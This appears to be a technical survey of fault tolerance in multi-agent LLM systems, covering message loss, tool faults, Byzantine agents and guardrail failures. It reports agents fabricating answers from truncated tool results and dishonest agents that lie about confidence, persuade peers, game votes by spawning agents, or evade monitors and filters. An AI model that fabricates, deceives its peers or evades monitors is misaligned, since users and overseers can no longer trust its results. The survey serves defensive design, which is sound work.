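Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, carried out more than 29,000 runs on 100 tasks. The tasks covered online shopping, website administration, the forum Reddit, software repair and office work. The agents ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B or Qwen3.5-9B, in one of three workflows:

- **Sequential:** a planner instructs a worker, the worker passes its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to an agent that makes the final decision.
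- **Hierarchical:** a supervisor instructs the worker, receives its evidence, and does the checking and deciding itself.
- **Flat:** the same chain as in the sequential workflow, plus a direct link that carries a copy of the worker's evidence to the deciding agent.

The researchers injected faults into requests for work, observations (results returned by a tool or website) and evidence handoffs (the worker's findings, sent to the agent that checks them or decides). The main comparison included six faults. One was a lost request. The other five affected the evidence handoff, where the message was lost, missed its deadline, arrived incomplete or with its meaning changed, or was replaced by an outdated message.

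Of the 15,882 faults that reached their target in this comparison, 80.2% ended in task failure. This figure applies only to faults that agents encounter. In 3,600 other runs with faults lower in the network, 36% showed no recorded effect on the messages agents received. Some tasks counted as successful only if the run produced the expected evidence as well as the right answer. In one Reddit task, for example, the final answer was correct, but the run failed because the verifier had accepted a message with three required fields missing.

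Zhou and colleagues call a failure silent if the run continued without any immediate rejection or stop and then failed. Among 8,335 failures with complete detection records, 20.7% were silent, but the rate depended heavily on the fault:

| Fault | Silent share of failures |
|---|---|
| Evidence arrives incomplete | 76.2% |
| Evidence arrives with its meaning changed | 26.3% |
| Outdated evidence arrives | 10.0% |
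| Request lost | 2.3% |
| Evidence lost | 0% |
| Evidence misses its deadline | 0% |

If a message is lost, the surrounding program can detect that an agent is missing something it needs, but an agent that receives an incomplete message still has something to work with, so the run continues.

The most harmful fault also varied between tasks. In the flat workflow, changed meaning caused 99.6% of shopping runs to fail but only 3.1% of software-repair runs. Incomplete evidence caused 53.0% of shopping runs and all software-repair runs to fail. The software tasks required explicit evidence for the final decision, so some of those software-repair failures may reflect the scoring rule rather than bad repairs.

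### Why a second path helped

The flat workflow succeeded in 53.0% of runs with a fault, compared with 3.3% for the sequential workflow and 3.2% for the hierarchical one. Nearly all of this advantage came from the extra link, which carried a copy of the evidence directly from the worker to the deciding agent. When the evidence handoff to the verifier was lost, the deciding agent still had this copy, and the flat workflow's success rate was about 66.5 percentage points higher than that of either alternative. When a request or observation was lost, the difference was less than 0.7 points, because the worker had no evidence to copy yet.

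The main comparison therefore depends on which faults were tested. Five of the six affected the evidence handoff, where the extra link helps. If every fault had affected requests, the three workflows would have performed about equally.

Losing a message also does less damage if an agent can obtain the information again. These are the success rates on website administration with DeepSeek V4 Flash, counting only runs whose fault-free counterparts succeeded:

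| Lost message | Sequential | Hierarchical | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 90.7% | 94.6% | 87.0% |
| Observation | 72.2% | 62.5% | 75.9% |
| Evidence handoff | 0% | 0% | 94.4% |

In these tasks, the worker looks at pages repeatedly, so it may see the missing data again. Of 110 sequential and hierarchical runs that lost an observation, 82 received a later table of data, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 that received no later table failed. The worker had finished browsing by the time of the evidence handoff. On the Reddit, software-repair and office tasks, agents had no later chance to get the missing information, and every run that lost a request or observation failed.

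Changing the model helped much less than adding a path. In a matched set of 1,408 faults, changing the model rescued between 0.2% and 4.5% of failed runs, while changing to the flat workflow rescued between 19.3% and 27.0%. But the extra path barely reduced silent failures, which occurred in 17.6% of sequential runs and 16.6% of flat ones. Because the flat workflow had far fewer failures overall, silent ones made up over half of its failures.

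All three workflows kept the same structure throughout each run. An adaptive system could remove the second path. MetaGen, for example, can switch off a connection as long as some path to the final judge remains. A link that only repeats evidence would seem a good one to remove, because it adds nothing until another link fails.

### What protection recovered

Zhou and colleagues tested two kinds of protection in 1,098 further runs. Execution protection resends lost requests and discards duplicates. Evidence protection checks whether a message contains the evidence the task needs and obtains that evidence again if any is missing or inconsistent.

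Of 106 runs that failed without protection, 67.9% succeeded with execution protection and the other 32.1% succeeded with evidence protection. There was no overlap because resending a request does not repair an incomplete message, and checking evidence does not restart an action that never began. With both protections, every run succeeded under all five faults tested. In a separate test on Reddit tasks, evidence protection raised the success rate with incomplete messages from 44.4% to 77.8%, the same rate as without any fault.

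Recovery worked only while the system still had access to undamaged evidence. In one experiment with 18 runs per setting, the two protections together raised the sequential workflow from no successes to 18 when corruption affected only the original handoff. When the corruption also affected the replacement messages, no sequential run succeeded, but the flat workflow still completed all 18 runs through its extra link. When the corruption reached that link too, the flat workflow failed every time.

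A correct final result can hide the problem. In another test, the unprotected flat workflow completed every task, but an agent accepted incorrect evidence in 97.2% of runs. A developer who measured only task success would not have known that the system was relying on its last intact path.

### Other faults inside the group

Messages can also be faulty because of how agents plan, remember or understand their roles. In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) define 15 fault types covering planning, memory, reasoning, actions, role definitions, user instructions and communication. They inject these faults by changing prompts, rewriting agents' outputs or rerouting messages. To score robustness, they take the tasks a system solves without faults and measure the share it still solves with a given fault.

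The communication faults did little harm to MetaGPT, a team of agents that writes code. It scored above 93% when messages were duplicated, looped back to their sender or went to the wrong agents. This does not conflict with the findings of Zhou and colleagues, because nothing was missing. Fixed code in MetaGPT filters out surplus messages, so no model has to interpret them. Jia and colleagues did not test lost messages, and they could inject communication faults only in MetaGPT.

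Missing content had a larger effect. When the researchers removed essential details from an agent's output, MetaGPT still scored above 90%, since its agents could look the details up in a shared pool of messages. Camel, in which two agents talk only to each other, scored about 67%. The pool seems to work like the extra link in the flat workflow, but the two scores are not directly comparable because MetaGPT was writing code and Camel was shopping online.

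The most damaging fault was an instruction to trust everything other agents sent. It reduced MetaGPT's score to zero. In Table-Critic, where a judge agent reviews answers about tables, the score was 6.3% with GPT-5 and 70.6% with DeepSeek-V3, because GPT-5 followed the faulty instruction more closely. If a reviewer agent checks answers only because its prompt tells it to, changing the prompt can stop it from checking.

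### When a tool fails

Faulty tools cause similar problems, because an agent passes on its interpretation of their results. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) injected faults based on problem reports from 1,774 open-source projects that provide tools through the Model Context Protocol. About 71% of the injected faults were explicit error messages, 19% were wrong or malformed results, and 10% were delays or missing replies. Over 91% were permanent, so the tool stayed broken. Because the mix is based on reports, it may overrepresent lasting faults, which are easier to report than brief ones.

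With these faults, the average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. A larger model did not measurably help. The open model gpt-oss-120B finished 91.1% of its runs and the smaller gpt-oss-20B finished 95.6%. Chance could explain this difference, and the data are too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit from size. The software around the model may matter more. Agents built with LangChain lost less of their score than those built with two alternatives, though Iannillo and colleagues consider this evidence only suggestive. They tested single agents and did not include truncated results.

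*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four single agents on real files, databases and a local web server in 2,100 runs with planned faults. The agents answered correctly in 45.6% of runs, failed honestly in 37.1% and fabricated in 17.3%, meaning they stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. The fabrication rate ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B.

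The type of fault mattered more than the model. Truncated results led to fabrication in 38.3% of runs. When the operating system refused access to a file, agents fabricated in 15.3% of runs and failed honestly in 78.1%. "Fabrication" here includes more than invented data. One agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750, because it had added up the rows correctly but had received only half of them.

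Kaynar and colleagues also varied only the content that came back from the failed call:

| What the agent received | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misleading part of the data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A notice that the data was unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

Agents that received a notice did best, but most of the improvement came from not receiving the misleading fragment. Similarly, the five agent configurations in *AgentCheck* (2026) passed an average of 9.2 out of 10 tests when a tool failed to run properly, but only 4.8 when the tool returned poor data.

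A monitor that checked the agent's answers against the tool outputs cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% when results were truncated. The monitor engaged only after an error had appeared, and truncated results show no error. Even when it did engage, it could not flag a total calculated from half the rows, because the total matched the data the agent had received. Telling agents never to invent values did not help with truncated results, because the agents had not noticed that anything was missing.

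### A blocked message is also a missing message

A guardrail that blocks a message between agents causes a fault of its own, and without a notice the recipient cannot tell whether a filter stopped the message or the network lost it. None of these message-loss studies tested blocking by a guardrail, so applying their results to it is an inference. The results suggest that a correct block would often make the task fail in a system with only one path to the evidence. Redaction could be worse, because a message with a passage removed resembles the incomplete messages that usually caused silent failures. PropGuard's results fit this reasoning, since groups of agents did better when it repaired the source of an attack than when it cut links.

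*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested how single agents respond when a guardrail blocks their tool calls. It compared a bare refusal with one that named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm an exchange. On customer-service tasks, unprotected agents succeeded 72.7% of the time but made at least 33 forbidden calls. The guardrail stopped all forbidden calls, with task success of 68.9% for bare refusals and 70.9% for explanations. Agents went on to properly complete 34 blocked actions after bare refusals and 48 after explanations. Four of the five models did better with explanations, but the largest model's success rate fell from 75.9% to 71.2%. Each task ran only once per setting, so small differences are uncertain.

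Some guardrails also suggest what to do next. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) report in *MENTOR* that an agent may keep attempting blocked calls if it gets no permitted alternative. Their system recommends one. For example, if an agent tries to book a flight before checking the distance, the system blocks the booking and recommends the distance check. It also prevents the agent from ending the task while a required step remains.

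Explanations do not help an agent recover when the guardrail itself is mistaken. In one *TACT-Bench* (2026) case, staff had already approved a refund that the customer was entitled to. The guardrail blocked it three times because it did not accept the approval as proof of a completed review, and the customer did not get the money in that run. In *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026), a guardrail wrongly blocked nine authorised actions, and none of the nine runs recovered. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes one way to handle such cases, which is to alert a person once the agent has used up its permitted attempts.

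These results may not carry over fully to messages between agents. When a guardrail blocks a tool call, the agent it stops is also the one waiting for the result, but when it blocks a message, the sender and the waiting recipient are different agents. If the guardrail blocks the database agent's figures and notifies only that agent, the orchestrator keeps waiting or continues without the figures. The guardrail therefore needs to notify both agents and, in an adaptive system, any agent that has since joined and depends on the figures, such as the translator.

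For the email system, the notice could state that the guardrail withheld the department averages and that their values are unknown rather than zero. It could also list the steps that are still allowed. The guardrail's own code should write the notice in a fixed format. A notice that quoted the blocked text could deliver the instruction that the guardrail had stopped, and a hijacked agent could forge a notice if agents were able to write them. No study described here has tested this design in a group of agents.

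The flat workflow's extra link bypasses the verifier, which helps when the network loses a message but is dangerous when a guardrail has blocked one. If the guardrail checked only the link to the verifier, the direct copy would still carry the injected instruction to the deciding agent. A safer path would fetch the information again and put it through the same checks. In the email system, ordinary code could read the averages from the statistics table and return only numbers. If no clean source exists, the notification agent should hold the email while the orchestrator reports the gap to the user. Sending averages for three of the five departments would be worse, because the recipient might never notice that two were missing.

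## How many faulty or dishonest agents can a group tolerate?

Fetching evidence again does not help if the agent that supplies it is wrong or lying. In the email system, only the database agent reads the department figures, so the orchestrator has nothing to compare them with. A developer could have five agents calculate each average separately and use the answer that most of them give. How much this helps depends on whether the agents make the same mistakes and whether any of them is trying to mislead the others.

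### What a majority vote is worth

Suppose each of n agents errs with probability p, independently of the others. For an odd n, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, give the chance that a majority errs as

Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k agents from n. If five agents each err 10% of the time, the sum has three terms:

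| Agents that err | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² | 0.810% |
| 4 | 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 | 0.045% |
| 5 | 0.1⁵ | 0.001% |
| **3 or more** | | **0.856%** |

The vote cuts the error rate from 10% to about 0.9%. The rate falls further if the agents that are wrong give different answers, because two agents that give the right answer can then outnumber those behind any single wrong answer.

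A shared cause of error removes most of this benefit. Suppose that in 5% of tasks a mislabelled database column misleads all five agents, and that in the other 95% each agent is wrong independently about 5.3% of the time. Each agent is still wrong 10% of the time, but the majority is wrong 5.1% of the time, six times as often as when all errors are independent. Adding more agents cannot bring the majority's error rate below 5%.

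*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent votes a group is worth:

effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between two agents' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. In the example, ρ is about 0.47, so the five agents count as about 1.7 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of agents would count as only 1/ρ, or about 2.1. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by showing that the variance of the vote stops shrinking as agents are added if their errors stay correlated.

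Different language models make some of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated between models that come from the same developer or have the same base architecture, and between models that are individually accurate. Replacing every agent with a more accurate model may therefore make the remaining mistakes more alike.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. By comparison, if 15 models were each right 75% of the time and made their errors independently, the majority would be correct about 98% of the time.

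Choosing dissimilar models helps a little. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups selected for diversity gave fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks. The reduction was 0.9 wrong answers per 100 questions on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. On Humanity's Last Exam, it was 4.3 per 100, but the diverse groups also gave 1.2 fewer correct answers per 100 and left more questions unanswered.

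Running agents on different models does not protect a group if all the agents read the same poisoned record. Five database agents that query one table can all follow an instruction hidden in it, so a developer who wants independent votes also needs independent sources.

### Crashes and lies

Computer scientists worked out how many faulty members a group can tolerate long before language models existed. If members can only crash, a group needs 2f + 1 members to survive f crashes, or three members for one crash and five for two. The f + 1 members left after f crashes are still a majority of the original group. Any two majorities share at least one member, so two parts of the group cannot approve contradictory decisions. Patel and colleagues cite Paxos and Raft, two protocols for keeping copies of data consistent, as examples of this limit.

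This limit assumes that every member either follows the protocol or stops. A Byzantine agent may behave in any way, including telling different agents different things. A group of three agents cannot tolerate even one Byzantine member. Suppose the orchestrator tells the translation agent and the notification agent whether to send an email, and the two compare their orders. The notification agent was told "send", but the translation agent reports that it was told "hold". Either the orchestrator gave two different orders or the translation agent is lying, and the notification agent cannot tell which.

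A fourth agent's report can settle the matter. In general, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f Byzantine ones, so it needs four members to tolerate one, seven to tolerate two and ten to tolerate three. Anand and Pappas (2026) explain in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* that this assumes all members can message one another directly, messages arrive reliably and on time, and recipients know who sent them.

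If some members cannot message each other directly, the group must also satisfy

f < κ/2

where κ is the connectivity of the graph, the smallest number of agents whose removal would split it. The email system is a star, with every message passing through the orchestrator, so κ is 1 and the system cannot tolerate a single Byzantine agent. Adding more agents around the same orchestrator would not change that. To tolerate one, the graph would need a connectivity of at least three.

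Both limits concern agreement, which doesn't guarantee that the agreed answer is correct. If a mislabelled column misleads every honest agent, they will all agree on the wrong average even with a perfect protocol.

### Trimming extreme values

When agents report numbers, a simple filter can limit the damage from false values. Each honest agent discards the f lowest and f highest values it receives and uses the rest. Suppose five agents report a department's average length of service as 4, 5, 5, 6 and 100 years. The plain average is 24. With f = 1, the filter discards 4 and 100, and the remaining values average about 5.3.

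If at most f values are false, every value that survives lies within the range of the honest ones. A false value above that range could survive only if f other false values ranked above it, which would require f + 1 false values. If the values are 4, 5, 5, 100 and 100, and both 100s are false, a filter set to f = 1 removes the 4 and only one 100, and the remaining values average 36.7.

A dishonest agent can still shift the result slightly by reporting a plausible value such as 6. The filter also discards honest outliers, so if four agents read an outdated table and only the fifth read the current one, trimming would remove the only correct figure.

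Text has no lowest or highest value, so a filter needs scores that it can sort. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025), worker agents write answers and evaluator agents score each answer on five criteria. The system combines the scores by taking their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. For single numbers, this is the ordinary median, which is 5 in the example above.

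Jo's design needs more than half of each group to be honest, rather than more than two thirds, because agents sign their messages and the network has a known maximum delay. Signatures would stop the translation agent in the earlier example from forging an order from the orchestrator.

### One faulty agent in three kinds of team

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, ran one of the first broad tests of faulty agents in different structures. They made one agent err in each of six systems running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. The tasks were coding, mathematics, translation and judging text. The structures stayed fixed, and even AgentVerse, which can recruit agents as needed, used four agents throughout.

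| Structure | How agents communicate | Fall in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | A higher-level agent oversees others that also talk to each other | 5.5% |
| Flat | All agents talk to each other, with no leader | 10.5% |
| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7% |

Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchy's advantage to the higher-level agent, which sees several answers to the same subtask and can reject a bad one. The advantage may therefore come from having several answers rather than from having an agent in charge. In both hierarchical systems, the faulty agent was one that proposed answers, never the one that judged them. In a flat and a linear system, coding scores fell further when higher-level agents were faulty than when subordinate agents were. A hierarchy with a faulty judge might lose much more than 5.5% of its performance.

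The drop in performance also depended on the task. It was 22.6% on coding and 4.7% on translation, perhaps because one wrong line can break a program, while a translation with one poor phrase still gets most of its score.

Two remedies helped the weaker structures. A "challenger" instruction told every agent to question what it received, and an "inspector" agent read and corrected messages on their way. In a linear coding team, one kind of fault lowered the score from 76.2 to 43.3. The challenger alone raised it to 70.7, the inspector alone to 74.4, and the two together to 75.0, which recovers

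(75.0 − 43.3) / (76.2 − 43.3) ≈ 96%

of the loss. When no agent was faulty, the challenger alone lowered the team's score slightly, to 74.6, while the team with both remedies scored 76.8. But the inspector was always honest, and an inspector that reads and rewrites every message would be an obvious target for an attacker.

Zhou and colleagues found that their flat workflow withstood message loss far better than their hierarchical one, which seems to conflict with these results, but the two teams use "flat" and "hierarchical" for different structures. In Zhou's experiments, the hierarchical supervisor had only one worker and so no second answer to compare, while the flat workflow did better because it had a spare copy of the evidence.

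Whether redundancy helps also depends on the fault. A second copy of the same evidence helps when one copy gets lost, but if the worker is wrong, both copies are wrong. A second agent that does the work independently helps in both cases. A developer should therefore check whether a structure provides extra copies, independent answers or both, since its name is not enough to tell.

### Why later experiments seem to disagree

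Later studies of Byzantine agents seem to contradict each other. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, found that a single Byzantine agent made agreement collapse, while Anand and Pappas restored agreement with a trimming filter. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, concluded that language-model agents are more reliable than traditional ones and can tolerate six Byzantine agents out of seven. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, found that the remedy from Zheng and Chen's study failed badly once an agent lied about its confidence.

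| Study | Honest agents | Bad agents | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berdoz and colleagues | 8 running Qwen3-14B | 1 to 4, told to prevent agreement | All honest agents settle on a number that one of them started with, and two thirds of the group vote to stop |
| Anand and Pappas | 15 running Llama-3.2-3B | A growing number, told to push values up or down | All honest agents hold the same number in the last round |
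| Zheng and colleagues | 1 running GPT-4o-mini | 6 running the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo | The group answers a question correctly |
| Lee and colleagues, hardest test | 4 running GPT-5.6-sol | 3 sending wrong answers with false confidence | Honest agents keep the right answer to a contest problem |

**Agreement by conversation alone.** In Berdoz and colleagues' game, agents had up to 50 rounds to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50, and had no reason to prefer any number. Even with no Byzantine agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The rate was 67.4% with Qwen3-14B and 15.8% with the smaller Qwen3-8B, and it fell as groups grew. Merely mentioning that Byzantine agents might exist lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

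When the researchers added real Byzantine agents, most failed runs ran out of time, and the honest agents rarely accepted a bad value. A timeout is a milder failure than a false decision, because the surrounding program can detect it and ask a person. The groups had eight honest agents and up to three Byzantine ones, which satisfies the 3f + 1 rule, so a suitable algorithm could have reached agreement.

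The instructions may have made matters worse. They told honest agents that success required all agents to propose the same value, which a single dishonest agent can always prevent. The actual rule for success covered only honest agents.

**Agreement with a filter in code.** The agents in Anand and Pappas's experiments also often failed to agree without a filter, even when the number of faulty agents was well within the classical limit. With a filter, they agreed in nearly every run. For example, at one common setting for the model's randomness, two Byzantine agents cut the success rate to 10%, and the filter raised it to 100%. Each figure comes from only ten runs.

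The two studies therefore support each other more than their headline results suggest. The limit of 3f + 1 means that some algorithm can reach agreement, but conversation between language models is not such an algorithm. Anand and Pappas also set an easier test, in which agents did not have to vote to stop and the final number did not have to come from an honest agent. Their filter probably kept working beyond the classical limit because the Byzantine agents did not know about it and pushed towards the extremes, which trimming removes. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an attacker could evade the filter by proposing values inside the honest range.

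The 2025 result from Zheng and colleagues relies on a much looser meaning of "Byzantine". The six bad agents in their experiment had the same helpful instructions as the good one but ran on a weaker model. Such an agent may switch to a better answer when it reads one, while a dishonest agent would not. For each task, the researchers also chose ten questions that the stronger model tended to get right and the weaker one wrong.

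These groups answered 70% to 90% of questions correctly on mathematics and 10% to 90% on a safety test, depending on the topology. The traditional agents in the main comparison answered everything correctly, but only two or three in seven were bad. The comparison shows that a mostly weak group of language models can follow a strong member, but not that such a group can withstand six dishonest members.

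Zheng and colleagues then gave more weight to agents with higher confidence. Lee and colleagues tested that method with one dishonest agent that always reported full confidence. In a fully connected group of seven whose strongest agents ran on GPT-5, average accuracy on commonsense questions fell from 69.0% to 14.3%.

**Judging answers for oneself.** Lee and colleagues propose Self-Anchored Consensus, in which no agent relies on another's account of its own confidence. In every round, each agent:

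1. scores its own answer and its neighbours' answers,
2. discards up to F neighbours' answers, starting with the lowest-scoring, if they score below its own,
3. revises its answer using the rest.

On the same commonsense questions, average accuracy ended where it began, at 69.5%. In the test with GPT-5.6-sol, three of the seven agents were dishonest, more than the classical limit allows. The honest agents' accuracy fell only from 100% to 93%, compared with 10% under confidence weighting. This result does not contradict the classical limit, which applies when members must guarantee exact agreement and can check a claim only by asking each other. An agent that can solve the problem itself has independent evidence about which answers are wrong.

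However, the four honest agents had scored 100% before they exchanged any messages, so they would have done better in that test without communicating. Collaboration helped more with smaller models. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the stronger honest agents gained about three points and the weaker ones gained between 13 and 17, depending on the topology. The method's main weakness is that an overconfident agent can give correct answers low scores and discard them.

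A group can also fail when the number of faulty or dishonest agents is within the classical limit. *Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that one persuasive, dishonest agent in a group of four lowered the honest agents' accuracy from 69% to 25%. Existing filters raised it only to between 32% and 46%, while additional training of the honest agents restored it to 69%.

### When members come and go

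All these calculations assume a known number of members, but in an adaptive system the limit can change when an agent joins or leaves. Seven agents, for example, can tolerate two Byzantine ones. If a group of seven contains two Byzantine agents and the orchestrator dismisses two honest agents that have finished their subtasks, the remaining five can tolerate only one, so the group is over its limit even though no agent has changed its behaviour.

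Adding agents helps a group withstand more Byzantine members only if enough of the newcomers are honest. Adding three agents to the seven raises the limit from two to three. But if one of the Byzantine agents created all three newcomers, the group could now have five Byzantine members, which is over the limit. An agent that can create other agents can therefore gain extra votes. A developer could prevent this by using the record of who delegated to whom to give each agent and all its descendants one shared vote.

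Changes in group size also make votes harder to count. A majority of seven agents is four. If the group grows to nine and some agents still require only four votes, two separate sets of four can approve contradictory decisions. If it shrinks to three and agents still require four votes, they can't reach a decision.

*Byzantine Agreement with Unknown Participants and Failures* (2021) presents algorithms whose members know neither the size of the group nor the number of Byzantine members, and extends some of them to groups that participants enter and leave. The condition n > 3f must still hold as the group changes, where n is the number of members and f is the number of Byzantine members. Chu argues that classical guarantees do not apply to networks of language-model agents, partly because they assume a fixed and known number of Byzantine members, while an infection can spread during use. This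 claim is too broad for the theory as a whole, because the 2021 algorithms do not require members to know that number.

Uncertainty about who is present can also cost time. *Optimal Good-Case Latency for Sleepy Consensus* (2025) examines how quickly a group can decide under favourable conditions. With a fixed membership, one round of messages can be enough as long as fewer than a third of the members are Byzantine. If participation is unknown or changing, one round is enough only up to

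1 − 1/√2 ≈ 29.3%

A group of 100 with 31 Byzantine members could therefore decide in one round if its membership were fixed, but would need at least two rounds otherwise. For language-model agents, an extra round usually means another call to every agent's model.

In practice, a developer often needs only an upper bound on the number of bad agents. Anand and Pappas set their filter to remove the six highest and six lowest values when the group actually had zero, two or four Byzantine agents, and all the runs succeeded. The filter also discarded many honest values, but the remaining ones were close together. This worked in groups of at least 15 agents, but the same setting would discard every value in a group of 12.

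Changing the links between agents can break a filter even if no agent joins or leaves. Lee and colleagues require a graph in which no part of the group is too weakly connected to the rest, so every agent has more than F neighbours. If an orchestrator removed links to save money and left an agent with F neighbours or fewer, the agent might discard every message it received.

None of the experiments described here tested a vote or filter against dishonest agents while members joined and left. Lee and colleagues exclude changing networks from their study, and Jo leaves the regrouping of workers and evaluators to future work.

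The closest test is *MeshHeal* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which studied agents that keep responding after their work has got worse. Neighbours with the same skill review each agent's output. If an agent's scores stay well below its peers', the network stops giving it ordinary work. It later receives occasional test tasks and can return if its scores recover.

In a test with six agents, two switched to a much weaker model at different times, and MeshHeal isolated them after an average of 8 and 12 tasks. After the researchers restored the stronger model, the two agents took about 45 more tasks to return to normal work. MeshHeal also isolated every degraded agent in networks of up to 576 agents, a third of which were degraded. Comparing agents with their peers was important, because in one test with other models, using a fixed score threshold instead isolated all four healthy agents.

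This shows that a group can change which agents do the work while it is running. But the list of agents and the links between them stayed fixed, and the bad agents were weak rather than dishonest. A dishonest agent could do good work until it had a chance to cause harm, or give its honest neighbours low scores so that the network isolated them instead.

Until someone tests these cases, a developer could keep the group's membership fixed during each decision. In the email system, the orchestrator would set the list of voters before the agents calculate an average, and a translator that joined during the count could not take part until the next vote. Every voter would then use the same total number of voters, though the developer would still have to estimate how many might be dishonest.

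## What happens when the guardrail itself fails?

A guardrail is also a component of the system, so it can fail just as an agent can. In the email system, a guardrail on outgoing summaries could fail in five ways:

| Failure | Example | Immediate result |
|---|---|---|
| Missed violation | It approves a summary that mentions a department head's sick leave | The private detail goes out |
| False alarm | It flags a harmless Portuguese summary as an attack | The email stops |
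| Slow answer | It takes 20 seconds to judge each message | Work queues up behind it |
| No answer | It crashes or returns an unreadable reply | The surrounding program has to decide without it |
| Outdated policy | Its rules predate the translation agent | It blocks the new route or leaves it unchecked |

An outdated policy is hard to notice because the guardrail still returns decisions promptly. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) gives an idea of how far accuracy can fall. It learns from recorded runs which tools normally follow one another and where each detail in a tool call comes from. In tests on seven single agents, it allowed 96.4% of harmless runs and stopped 96.8% of attacks when the tasks resembled those it had learned from. On different tasks for the same agents, the figures fell to 64.4% and 90.9%. The new tasks involved unfamiliar sequences of tools, and users more often left details such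 as account numbers for the agent to find in a file. An orchestrator that adds a translator also creates unfamiliar sequences, so a policy learned from the old group could become outdated mid-task.

### Failing open and failing closed

If a guardrail gives no valid answer, the program around it can let the action proceed (failing open) or stop it (failing closed). MAS-Guard fails open when its checks overrun their deadline. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, fails closed, according to finisky's *Inside Claude Code's YOLO Classifier*, a blog post that examines the program's code. Claude Code blocks an action if the classifier reviewing it times out or returns an error, so an unreliable classifier sends many decisions back to the user.

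A rough calculation shows when each choice does more harm. Suppose that a share p of the actions attempted during an outage are harmful, that each harmful action costs H if it goes ahead, and that stopping a harmless one costs D. Failing closed is cheaper if

pH > (1 − p)D

If one action in 1,000 is harmful, H has to be more than 999 times D. Emailing a salary table to an outsider could easily meet that condition, while reading a public web page probably would not. A developer can therefore set the default separately for each tool.

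An attacker who can cause an outage can time harmful actions to coincide with it, so p may be much higher during an outage than usual. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Shield to Target* that hostile input can overload guardrails that reason at length. A time limit caps the delay, but when it expires, the system must either skip the check or stop legitimate work.

Failing closed can do more harm than failing open when it blocks an action that would have reduced the damage. If the notification agent has already sent wrong figures, a crashed guardrail that blocks all email also blocks the correction.

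Failing closed often means asking a person, who can also miss a violation. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, each of 1,053 paid testers received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary prompts. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

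The testers were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic sells the product, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary use. Even so, a guardrail that passes hundreds of decisions to an inattentive user nearly fails open. Claude Code returns control to the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session.

### How false alarms add up

If each check has a false-alarm rate of a and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is

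1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

With a 1% false-alarm rate and 100 checks per task, about 63% of harmless tasks (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) would hit at least one false alarm. If the group grows and the task needs 200 checks, the share rises to 87%. Keeping the share below 5% over 100 checks would require a false-alarm rate of about one in 2,000.

False alarms often share a cause, so they can cluster in the same task. With 100 checks per task and a 1% false-alarm rate, each task gets one false alarm on average. If the alarms came in clusters of ten, they would affect only 10% of tasks, but each affected task would be much harder to finish.

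Combining two checks can reduce either false alarms or missed violations, but usually at the expense of the other. Suppose each check misses 10% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of harmless actions, with independent errors:

| Rule | Missed violations | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 10% | 2% |
| Block if either check objects | 1% | 3.96% |
| Block only if both object | 19% | 0.04% |

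Claude Code's classifier shows the same tradeoff between false alarms and missed violations. gu-log (2026), a site that summarises Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that on 10,000 real tool calls, the false-alarm rate was 8.5% for the first stage alone and 0.4% for the full classifier. If each task made 100 independent calls, the first stage would interrupt practically every task, and the full classifier would interrupt about 33% of them. But the full classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, while the first stage alone missed 6.6%.

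### One guardrail, many, or layers of both

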